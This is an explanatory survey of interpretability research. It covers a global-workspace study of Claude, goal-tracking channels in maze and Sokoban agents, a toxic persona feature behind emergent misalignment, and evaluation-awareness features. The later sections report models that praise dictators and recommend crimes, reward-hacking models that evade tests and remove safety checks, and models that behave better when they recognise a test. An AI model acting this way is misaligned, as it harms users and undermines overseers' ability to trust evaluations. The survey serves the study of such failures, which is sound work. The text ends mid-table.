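The theory explains *access consciousness*, the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. Philosophers disagree about how this relates to *phenomenal consciousness*, or subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position.

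They began by looking for representations that a model could put into words. At each layer ℓ, they calculated

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the list of activations at layer ℓ and token t, and h_final,t′ is the list at the last layer, at the same token or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first list alters the second. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over 1,000 prompts and combined it with the matrix that turns the final activations into a score for each word. This gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Adding to the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, in a typical context, to say "spider" now or later. They call the method the *Jacobian lens*. About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, and the part of the activations made up of such small combinations is the *J-space*.

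The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in a layer's activations, but it has a large effect on reasoning. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the "spider" direction was active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping it for the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, these swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time.

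A workspace should also make the same information available for different purposes. Exchanging "France" for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such exchanges were less consistent across 16 types of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, working in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when the researchers doubled their strength.

Other processing continues without the J-space, as unconscious processing does in the brain. When the model read a Spanish passage and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space, it said the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Suppressing the most active J-space directions reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero, but hardly affected performance on tasks such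 as classifying sentiment or finding an answer in a text.

Gurnee and colleagues also report three structural similarities to a workspace. First, the J-space carries coherent content only in a band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. Second, its capacity is limited. While the model processed a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present at any moment across the whole band. Third, its contents reach many parts of the network. The next layer's neurons amplify its directions up to about ten times as much as random directions, and certain attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, specialise in passing on its contents. When the researchers inserted a concept, the model reported it 54% of the time. Disabling the 1% of heads that best pass on the J-space's contents reduced that rate to 9%, while disabling random heads did not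 reduce it.

Some of these similarities follow from how the researchers chose the directions. They selected directions for their average effect on the model's words, so we would expect the model to be able to report them and later layers to respond strongly to them. The selection does not explain why changing an unspoken "spider" alters a calculation, or why the model can continue in Spanish after the exchange, so these results are better evidence for a workspace.

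### What a workspace leaves open

Gurnee and colleagues also tested how the J-space affects the way Claude talks about experience. When they suppressed its most active directions, Claude described its stream of consciousness in more mechanical and detached language. Changes of equal size in other directions had little effect. On its own, this result could suggest that the researchers had cut the model off from experiences it normally reports.

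But the same thing happened when they asked Claude to describe what a person feels on opening a letter from someone they have not heard from in years. The description was still detailed but read more like a log of events. The J-space therefore supports writing about experience in general, including imagined experiences. Berg and colleagues report no comparable test. If suppressing the deception features also made Llama more likely to say that a thermostat was conscious, Llama's claims about itself would be much less interesting.

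In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, the neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026) interpret the evidence more boldly. They developed the neuronal version of global workspace theory with Jean-Pierre Changeux, and Anthropic invited their commentary. They hold that being conscious of something is just having it enter the workspace, so a machine could be conscious in this sense. They call the discovery a landmark in consciousness research and count the J-space as evidence of the global availability that their theory requires.

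Dehaene and Naccache also list important differences between Claude and the brain. Recurrent loops keep information active in the brain's workspace, while a transformer passes information forward through its layers once for each token. However, a transformer can feed its output back in as text, and its successive layers can partly substitute for repeated processing. Claude also has no body and no lasting memory of its own past. Dehaene and Naccache think these differences call for caution in comparing Claude with a human mind.

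In the brain, information also enters the workspace through *ignition*, a sudden change after which the information is either widely available or not available at all. To test for something similar, Gurnee and colleagues gave the model a blend of two country names. Activations in the early layers changed gradually with the proportions of the blend, but from about the start of the J-space's band they switched sharply from one country to the other. Dehaene and Naccache had written in their first draft that ignition had not yet been fully demonstrated. They regard such additional analyses as evidence of a system with limited capacity, but are still unsure whether its limits resemble those of the human workspace.

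Other readers are less convinced. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness*, an essay on the blog The Intrinsic Perspective, argues that interpretations that do not treat the model like a person fit the data better. It also criticises Anthropic for releasing such large studies without peer review. *J-Space*, a Hugging Face tutorial that reproduces a small example on an open model, concludes that the work does not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

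That conclusion is reasonable, because someone can accept every experimental result and still reject the theory that links a workspace to consciousness. Some rival theories require particular biological materials or physical structures, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings are irrelevant to those theories. Even if workspace theory is correct, it would be unclear whose experience a model was reporting. Gurnee and colleagues found that the workspace exists before the training that turns a model into an assistant, and that the assistant's point of view appears in it only afterwards. A model could therefore have a workspace but no settled "I" to call conscious.

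## Goal-tracking channels in a maze-solving network

Claims that an agent has a goal are easier to test than claims that it is conscious, which nobody can check from outside. Anyone can watch where an agent goes, and one with a goal should keep reaching the same result by different means when circumstances change. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. They identified channels that mark where the cheese is, and could often send the agent somewhere else by changing one number in one channel.

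A claim to have found the agent's goal needs separate evidence for three things: that part of the network encodes the target's location, that this encoding steers the agent's movements, and that the agent pursues the target as a goal.

### Cheese or corner

Langosco and colleagues had trained the network by reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes rewarded actions more likely. The agent sees an image of the whole maze, starts at the bottom left and moves one square at a time. Reaching the cheese earned a reward of 10 and ended the run. During training, the cheese was always on a random free square in the 5×5 block at the top right.

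During training, an agent that sought cheese would therefore have moved in much the same way as one that headed for the corner and then looked around. Their behaviour would differ only when the cheese was outside the corner area. Langosco and colleagues trained similar networks with other block sizes, and those trained with cheese only within a 1×1 or 2×2 block did not pursue cheese outside the top-right area.

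Mini and colleagues tested the 5×5 network on 5,239 mazes in which the path to the cheese and the path to the corner split at some square. The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: from the cheese to the corner in a straight line, from the split to the cheese in steps, and from the split to the cheese in a straight line. The last should not matter to an agent whose only goal is to collect the cheese quickly, because it cannot walk through walls. Turner, Mini and colleagues (2023), in a blog post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, give a stranger example. In one maze the agent went four squares out of its way for the cheese, but in another, where the cheese was further from the corner, it would not make a two-square detour.

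Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals depending on the context. The statistics fit that description but would also fit a single rule, such as "go up and right unless cheese is nearby". In some mazes the agent went to neither the cheese nor the corner.

### Channels that mark the cheese

One layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16×16 grid of activations. In channel 55, the positive values appear where the cheese is and move when the cheese moves. Mini and colleagues looked through all 128 channels and picked out 11 that track the cheese in this way.

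To test this, they ran the network on a second maze and copied the activations of these 11 channels into its run on the first. If the channels carry only the cheese's location, copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place should change nothing. Across 200 mazes, copying changed the agent's most likely move at the split in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place and 40% when it was in a different place. The network produces the copied activations by itself, so this test avoids the doubts about clamping Claude's features far above their normal range.

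Another comparison gave weaker results. The researchers averaged the change in the probabilities of the agent's moves over every free square in 30 mazes.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

Moving the cheese increased the effect of replacing channels only for the cheese-tracking channels. But replacing these channels still had 70% as large an effect when the cheese had not moved, so they probably carry other information too. Mini and colleagues also point out that the average may hide large changes at a few important squares.

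### Redirecting the agent

The researchers then set a single activation in channel 55 to 5.5, at the grid position of a square they had chosen, and left the layer's other 32,767 activations alone. The agent often went to that part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. To measure how well this worked, they removed the cheese, targeted each square in turn and calculated

score = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

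where p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path. For a path of two moves with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √0.36, or 0.6. On 13×13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels.

These scores are not success rates. If every move on a ten-step path had a probability of 0.695, the agent would follow the whole path without a mistake only 2.6% of the time, although it might still arrive after a wrong turn. The edits worked best for squares near the route to the top-right corner. They also made squares further from that route more likely destinations, but those squares remained harder to reach.

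Putting real cheese on the chosen square redirected the agent more reliably than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network has other cheese-tracking circuits they did not find. The edits may also have been less reliable because one high value per channel only crudely imitates the pattern that real cheese produces.

### Location and motivation

A reader of the blog post asked why the researchers called channel 55 part of the agent's "cheese-seeking motivation", when it might just encode where the agent believes the cheese is. Changing that belief could send the agent to a different place without changing what it seeks. The researchers replied that "motivation" is shorthand for whatever part of the computation draws the agent to a target that normally follows the cheese. This definition is reasonable, but it makes the motivation a property of a larger circuit, and channel 55 is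 only one input to it.

Another experiment by Mini and colleagues supports the reader's interpretation. They subtracted the layer's activations for a maze without cheese from its activations for the same maze with cheese, and called the result the "cheese vector". Subtracting this vector while the agent moved made it much less likely to turn towards the cheese, and often had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Adding the vector had no effect, though one would expect it to increase the agent's attraction to cheese if the vector represented the strength of that attraction. Subtracting the vector also worked in other mazes, but only if their cheese was within about two squares of its position in the original maze, which suggests that the vector represents cheese at a particular place.

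*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, a follow-up project on the same network, examined the last convolutional layer, where many channels indicate a direction for the agent to move. When the cheese is in the top-right block, these directions lead to it, but when it is elsewhere, they often lead to the corner. The network can therefore encode the cheese's location halfway through its layers and still send the agent somewhere else.

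The edits are good evidence that the 11 channels encode the location of the cheese and that this encoding helps steer the agent, though not always. They do not show that the agent pursues cheese as a goal. To test that, one would want to block the agent's usual route and see whether it found another. These mazes do not allow such a test because they have no loops, which leaves only one path between any two squares.

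The agent's ordinary behaviour is better evidence for a goal. The agent usually found cheese outside the training area, even though it had to leave the path to the corner. But it sometimes passed cheese by to save two squares, which an agent whose goal was to get cheese would be unlikely to do.

### Plans in a box-pushing game

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. The player cannot pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level impossible. Guez and colleagues built an agent that learned the game by reinforcement learning without being given a model of how its moves change the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) asked whether such an agent plans. They say an agent plans if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

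They trained probes on the agent's activations to predict two things about each square: the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. They also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent wait five steps before starting, which suggests that it used the time to improve its plan.

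Bush and colleagues then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They added the probe's direction for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and its direction for the first move of the long route at the appropriate square. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent solved the level by the long route.

| Layer edited | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
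|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits of similar size worked in up to a third of cases, so some of the effect may come from disturbing the agent. But the trained probes did much better at every layer.

The Sokoban experiment is closer to a test for a goal than the maze edits were. In the maze, the researchers moved the target and the agent followed it. In Sokoban, the researchers left the targets in place, discouraged one route, and supplied only the first direction of another. The agent worked out the rest of the new route and completed the level. Bush and colleagues also show the agent revising its plans when walls appear or disappear during a level, but they give individual examples, not a measured success rate.

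*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a similar agent's activations predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found that the plan could be read from individual channels without a probe. It classified 59 of the agent's 96 channels as path channels. A high activation at a square in one of these channels means that a box or the agent will later move from that square in a certain direction.

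To check this classification, they erased what chosen channels had stored from the previous step, but let the network recompute those channels' activations from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still lowered it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels does not fully explain the difference.

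They also edited channels to change the agent's next move. This worked in 86.3% of cases with the channels for box movements. The success rate was highest, at 99.7%, with a group of channels that store only the agent's next move. Since those channels contain nothing about where the boxes should end up, the success of an edit is a poor guide to whether a channel encodes a goal.

The connections between channels provide better evidence that the network has a goal. Some connections extend paths forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. If a path meets an obstacle, negative values spread back along it and erase it, so another path can replace it. If two paths compete, the one with stronger activations suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the agent is a *mesa-optimizer*, a trained system that learns to pursue a goal through internal reasoning.

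This is a claim about the whole agent, but unlike an argument from a single unit, it includes an account of how the parts work together. The word "optimizer" may still be too strong, because the mechanism searches for a route that works without comparing the lengths of different routes. Training penalised the agent for every step, yet the path channels do not represent a path's length. The agent usually prefers short routes because a short path connects a box to a target sooner, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two routes.

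### Goals in language-model agents

A language model can receive its goal in words, which makes it easier to vary the circumstances. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) told GPT-OSS-20B to reach a goal square on a text grid. Rotating or reflecting the grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run.

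Fetching a key is a different means to the same end, so this is evidence of goal-directed behaviour. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model picked up the now useless key in 17% of runs. On grids with two equally short routes, one with a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

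The researchers also trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations. On average, the probes placed the goal less than two squares from its true position, even on 15×15 grids. Of the model's moves that were not optimal on the true grid, 57.9% were optimal on the reconstructed one. The researchers infer that many of the model's mistakes come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. Chance could explain part of the 57.9%, because on an open grid two of the four possible moves bring the agent closer to a goal that lies diagonally from it.

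Replacing activations in a single layer, at the tokens where the probes had worked, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when the researchers replaced activations in all layers at once, at the tokens describing the grid or just before the answer. In the maze network, the location of the cheese was easy to read and edit, but the agent did not reliably pursue it. GPT-OSS-20B behaved much more as if it had a goal, yet editing the activations where researchers could read the goal's location did not redirect it.

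Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026), in *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, had more success with edits. They count something as a goal only if it is in place before the model acts, allows different means of carrying it out, and persists while the model acts. They asked a Qwen coding model to program several operations in order, such as checking a list for palindromes, and found 122 attention heads that carry information about the next operation. From these heads' outputs, they could correctly describe the operation about 90% of the time, three tokens before its code began.

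Copying the heads' outputs into a program in a different language made the model write the same operation there in up to 96% of cases, using different tokens. The heads therefore seem to encode which operation to perform, not just which tokens to write next. These figures may be somewhat too high, because the language model judging the results gave credit for partial matches. Preventing the 122 heads from reading the task reduced performance only slightly, but doing the same to 250 heads reduced it greatly. As in the duplicate-unit circuit, other components could do the same job.

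A transformer uses up a layer each time it passes a state from one token to the next, and the information about the current operation lasts longer than those transfers could carry it. Sen Sharma and colleagues propose that the model instead keeps rereading the task in the prompt and comparing it with the code written so far. When they changed what the 250 heads read from the task description, the model switched to an operation from the other task about 94% of the time.

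Some theories of intention require a single state that lasts until the action is complete, and by that standard the model has no goal. Others allow a goal to be retrieved when needed. The second standard seems more sensible, since a shopper who rereads her list in every aisle still intends to buy what is on it. But it also means that part of what keeps the model pursuing its goal is in the prompt, outside the network.

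Sen Sharma and colleagues tested whether the encoding persists over time, which is easier than persisting despite obstacles. They report that models of this size do not robustly overcome unexpected obstacles. The heads show what the model is about to do, but not whether it would find another way if its first attempt failed.

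## A persona feature and misaligned behaviour across tasks

The maze and Sokoban studies each tested an agent on one kind of task. Calling a language model *misaligned*, meaning that it tends to give harmful or malicious answers, is a claim about its behaviour across many kinds of task. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied this broader behaviour and found a "toxic persona" feature that was active in all the misaligned models they examined. By steering the feature, they could make a well-behaved model misaligned or suppress misalignment in other models.

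### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, training the finished model further on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with insecure code. The model then praised dictators and recommended crimes in reply to questions unrelated to code. This effect is called *emergent misalignment*. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48 chosen in advance. When Betley and colleagues presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared, so insecure code alone does not explain it.

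Wang and colleagues showed that the effect is not specific to code. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, with a correct answer, an obviously wrong one and a subtly wrong one for each question. They then fine-tuned separate copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers. When they asked a model trained on bad car advice for ten quick ways to make money, its list began with robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme.

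The misalignment score comes from 44 questions on topics such as health, dangerous activities and what the model would do as ruler of the world. Another model graded each answer for malice from 1 to 5, and the score is the share of answers graded 4 or 5. Each set of bad training answers produced misalignment, and none of the good sets did.

Wang and colleagues also trained the reasoning model o3-mini by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for inaccurate answers. The resulting models also became broadly misaligned, even though a reward is only a number and contains no malicious text to copy. Their written reasoning sometimes mentioned another character, such as a "bad boy" persona. The researchers took this as a sign that the training strengthens something the model already contains.

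### Finding the feature

To look for it, they used an SAE with 2.1 million features, trained on the middle layer of GPT-4o before its chat training. For each feature i, they calculated

Δᵢ = average activation after fine-tuning − average activation before

on the 44 questions. They ranked the features by their average increase in nine misaligned models and kept the top 1,000. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these at one fixed strength. For the 40 features that caused the most misalignment, they tried a range of strengths and used the highest at which no more than 10% of answers were incoherent. They selected ten features for closer study. The strongest was number 10 in the original ranking.

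The researchers worked out what this feature represented only afterwards. The web passages that activated it most were quotations from morally dubious characters, and the conversations that did so included many *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to make a model ignore its restrictions. To check this pattern, the researchers compared 15,000 jailbreaks with 15,000 ordinary prompts. When they paired prompts at random, the feature's peak activation was higher on a jailbreak that gave the model an unrestrained character than on an ordinary prompt in 96% of pairs, and higher than on another kind of jailbreak in 93%. This comparison supports a label better than a handful of top passages does.

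### From the feature to the model

Steering the feature up made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character, and steering it down suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in the feature's activation also perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the subjects Wang and colleagues tried.

Drawing conclusions about a whole model from one feature is better justified here than it was for Claude's secrecy feature, because Wang and colleagues compared their feature with the behaviour of whole models, while Templeton and colleagues had compared theirs with passages of text. For each model, Wang and colleagues measured the feature's activation and scored the model's answers to 44 questions, using a grader that saw only the questions and answers. They then showed that steering the feature could change those answers. Their argument doesn't depend on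 what the feature is called, because it relies on a measured connection between the feature and the model's behaviour. An argument such as "this unit responds to deceptive text, so this network is deceptive" lacks that connection.

Fine-tuning adjusts a model to reduce its *loss*, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the training answers. In another experiment, steering GPT-4o towards the toxic persona lowered its loss on every set of bad advice and raised it on almost every set of good advice. This suggests that training on bad advice tends to strengthen the feature, and that the misbehaviour spreads because the feature affects answers on many subjects.

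The perfect separation is partly due to the researchers picking the feature from those that had risen most in nine of the misaligned models. But they had not selected it for staying low in the models trained on good answers, so this half of the result is new information. They also chose the best of 1,000 features by steering on the same 44 questions, which probably exaggerates its effect.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the search on four models with publicly available weights in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*. They compared each misaligned model with one trained on good answers about the same subject, so that changes due to the subject would cancel out. They then chose candidates with relevant labels, such as manipulation or sarcasm, from the features that had changed most.

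| Model | Candidates that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering one feature | Highest rate from fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 9 of 29 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7 of 39 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 of 33 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5 of 25 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

The last column shows the highest rate from the paper's results by subject. The paper's summary table gives lower figures for Llama and Qwen, and using them would make Llama's best feature appear stronger than fine-tuning.

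Vetter and colleagues also steered 50 random features per model, drawn from the 200 that had risen most. In the three models with reported figures, the random features had an average misalignment rate of at most 0.2%, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the candidates. Relevant labels therefore helped find effective features, although four out of five candidates still failed. How much a feature had risen did not predict how well it steered.

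Steering does not recreate the fine-tuned model. In Gemma 3, steering with one feature caused misaligned answers almost twice as often as fine-tuning did. In Gemma 2 and Qwen, the features that were best at causing misalignment did not consistently suppress it across subjects. Arditi and Chen (2025), in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models*, had already found villain and gaslighting features in Llama and Qwen. Three of the four effective Llama features in the later study were among those Arditi and Chen had reported, even though the two teams selected features differently.

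### A rise before measurable misbehaviour

Wang and colleagues then tested whether the toxic persona feature could give an early warning of misalignment. They fine-tuned models on 6,000 answers each, varying the proportion of bad ones. Misalignment became measurable when 25% of the health answers or 75% of the code answers were bad. The feature was already substantially more active at 5% bad answers, when the misalignment score was still zero.

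"Early" here refers to the proportion of bad data, because these were different models, not one model at successive stages of training. The models at 5% bad data may not have been misaligned at all. The rise would still help a developer check for bad training data, but calling those models misaligned because of it would contradict the only behavioural evidence available. As with Claude's deception features, the value of a warning also depends on how common the problem is.

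There is better evidence from models that learned to cheat. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that modified, skipped or otherwise evaded the tests they were supposed to pass. The resulting model scored zero on the 44 questions, but the toxic persona feature was more active than in a model trained on honest answers. Separate tests found that the cheating model was more likely to

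- answer confidently when a question required tools it did not have,
- remove safety checks that got in the way of its task, and
- invent facts about events after its training data ended.

In this case, the feature became more active in a model with real problems that the main test had missed, but it may not have caused all of them. Steering ordinary GPT-4o towards the toxic persona increased the second and third kinds of misbehaviour but not the first. A different feature, active on conversations in which one character deceives another, was among the most effective at increasing the first.

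A feature's activation can also rise without coherent misalignment. For each of 23 features that had caused misalignment under steering, Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 web documents that activated the feature most. The feature's activation rose in 21 of the 23 cases. But the models often wrote something resembling a web page instead of answering the question, and they did not reliably give coherent malicious answers.

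### Other features and other causes

The toxic persona feature accounts for only part of the misbehaviour, even in the models where it works best. Steering GPT-4o towards it led the model to recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering towards a feature for sarcasm and satire did reduce accuracy. Wang and colleagues compared the kinds of misbehaviour in each fine-tuned model with the kinds each feature produced, and no model's pattern matched that of any single feature.

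Someone who monitored only the toxic persona feature would miss the weakening of features that protect against misalignment. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features that weakened most after training on bad advice. The one that weakened most is normally most active at the start of the assistant's replies. Strengthening it reduced both misalignment and incoherence to below 1% in all the misaligned models. Many of the features that could restore good behaviour when strengthened caused little misalignment when the researchers suppressed them in the original model.

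Ranking features by how much they change can also miss important causes. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, instead estimated how much each feature contributed to a particular answer:

contribution ≈ −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

Here d is the feature's direction, a is the list of activations and ā is its average over many prompts. The slope g measures how the loss on that answer changes with the activations. If moving one unit along d lowers the loss by 0.5, and the activations are two units further along d than average, the contribution is about 1. A feature that is just as active but has no effect on the loss contributes 0.

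They applied this to a model trained on bad health advice, comparing its misaligned and aligned answers to the same prompts. The top feature, which they called "provocative", was active on emotionally charged political writing. It steered a well-behaved model towards misalignment more strongly than any other feature they tested. In a second experiment, the same feature ranked first for a different fault, in which a model endorses a user's beliefs when it shouldn't. A feature can therefore strongly affect misalignment without being specific to it.

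Wang and colleagues also made their models misaligned on purpose, and other ways of training can have different effects. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models fine-tuned on an equal mix of bad advice and ordinary chat showed significant emergent misalignment. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on text written by people, some models gave bad answers while the toxic persona feature's activation stayed low. One of them, trained on harmless Python functions, suggested urinating on one's own lawn every morning to assert dominance over a neighbour.

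Wang and colleagues think this is a different effect, because such answers appeared mainly when the models were becoming incoherent. When they excluded models above a set level of incoherence, misalignment fell below 1%. Even so, the feature did not flag these bad answers, and it might also miss coherent misalignment that does not involve a villainous character.

The researchers acknowledge that their task was unusually easy because they already knew what misbehaviour to look for, could reproduce it readily, and compared models before and after a short period of training. They tested part of the method without the 44 questions by ranking features on the training examples alone. The toxic persona feature came 58th out of 2.1 million, so someone reading the top 100 could have found it. But testing whether it caused misbehaviour still required questions that brought the misbehaviour out.

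A similar problem arises when further training appears to remove misalignment. Training on 120 examples of secure code reduced one model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. But after the health training, the toxic persona feature was still more active than it had been originally. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) cites work in which later harmless training hid emergent misalignment from general tests, but it still appeared on prompts resembling the original training data. The feature's remaining activity could be a sign of hidden misalignment, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

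### Whether misaligned models share a direction

If the same internal change occurred in every misaligned model, a feature found in one could be used to check others. Soligo and colleagues reported in 2025 that models trained on different kinds of bad advice had very similar misalignment directions. They calculated each direction by subtracting a model's average activations on aligned answers from those on misaligned answers. Removing one model's direction from other models reduced their misaligned behaviour.

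Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for shared components in three versions of a small Qwen model, trained respectively on bad medical, financial and sports advice. They ranked each version's attention heads by how much each head moved the activations towards that version's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five for all three versions. Haseeb and Tahir then replaced the output of each version's top five heads with the output of the same heads in the original model.

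| Training advice | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The selected heads clearly matter, although the test used only nine prompts and some misalignment remained in every version. The overlap between versions is less impressive than it looks, because Haseeb and Tahir calculated all three directions from one set of answers, which the medical version had written.

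Nadaf looked for shared structure before any harmful training. He gave a Qwen model identical answers, telling it in one run that the speaker was reckless and in another that the speaker was careful. The differences in activations lay in similar directions across four unrelated subjects. Removing these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding them to the original model produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

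This is strong evidence that the directions matter in that model. But removing them also stopped the model from learning to give bad advice, the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, and that may be why the broad misalignment disappeared.

The similarity between models no longer holds when their training data differ more. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) compared models trained on bad advice with models trained on insecure code. In the Olmo model, the cosine similarity was 0.77 between the medical and financial directions, but −0.04 between the medical and code directions. Removing the medical model's own direction lowered its misalignment rate from 4.48% to 1.30%, whereas removing the code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.28%.

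Low similarity between two directions does not rule out a shared feature. Suppose that training on medical advice changes three features by 1, 3 and 0, and training on code changes them by 1, 0 and 3. If the features' directions are at right angles, the cosine similarity is

(1 × 1 + 3 × 0 + 0 × 3) / (√10 × √10) = 0.1

although the first feature rises equally in both models. This may be why Wang and colleagues found the toxic persona in models trained on both code and advice. But the increase to 15.28% shows that a direction taken from one misaligned model can make another worse, so researchers have to test each new kind of model before relying on it.

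Li and colleagues also question whether fine-tuning gives a model an evil character that appears everywhere. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far each test prompt was from the training data in the model's activation space. After fine-tuning, the model's answers were less malicious on more distant prompts, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data. They reported the layer with the strongest correlation for each combination, which somewhat exaggerates the result.

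For comparison, they told unmodified models to act evil, and the average correlation was only −0.08. They take this as evidence that emergent misalignment differs from adopting a persona. But the correlation varied widely between models, from −0.66 in Olmo to +0.69 in Gemma, and Olmo's was about the same after fine-tuning, so the comparison is weak evidence against the persona explanation. The stronger results for the fine-tuned models suggest that a claim about a misaligned model should specify the kinds of prompt on which it misbehaves.

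## Evaluation-awareness features in safety assessments

Wang and colleagues deliberately made their models misaligned, so they knew what their feature should detect. A company preparing to release a model does not know whether it is misaligned and has to judge largely from tests. But a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use. Anthropic therefore looks inside its models for representations of being tested, suppresses them and runs the tests again to see whether the model's good behaviour overall depends on recognising the test. It reports the results in *system cards*, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

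### Signs of recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) reports that the model often remarked on being tested. The UK AI Security Institute, which tested an early version, found such remarks in 16.6% of its scenarios, compared with 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. But when the institute asked the models to sort scenarios into tests and real use, Sonnet 4.5 did about as well as its predecessors. It may therefore have been more willing to mention tests rather than better at recognising them, and earlier models may have noticed tests and gone along with them without saying so.

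Apollo Research, another outside evaluator, found no strategic deception by Sonnet 4.5, compared with rates of up to 12% for other models. Apollo could not rule out that the model's awareness of being tested partly explained this result, a caveat Fortune (2025) also reported.

Because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, Anthropic trained an SAE on the model's middle layer. The researchers compared an early version of the model with the final one and ranked features by how much their activation on test prompts had risen. One set, the "synthetic honeypots", gives an agent a chance to do something harmful for its own benefit. The feature that rose most on these was "fake or suspicious content". Features for fictional content, machine-generated text, and "rationalism and AI safety" also rose on various tests. On the honeypots, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts,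 so the model's own remarks about tests could not have caused the rise.

The same top ten also included features for word fragments, colons in structured data and JavaScript code. The researchers picked the four features that fitted their hypothesis and labelled them by hand. This is a reasonable way to choose candidates for an experiment, but the ranking alone is weak evidence that the model treats the scenarios as tests.

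### Suppressing the features

The experiment used 14 directions. Ten were SAE features: the four above and six others, such as "living in a simulation or dream". The researchers obtained the other four by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for a contrasting prompt, for example "The following is a real scenario" from "The following is a fictional scenario". They then subtracted one direction at a time, at a fixed strength, from the activations at every token.

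| Test | Mentions of testing, unsteered | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, most effective direction suppressed | Misaligned actions, Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic honeypots (100 prompts) | over 80% | 0% | 8–9% | about 11% |
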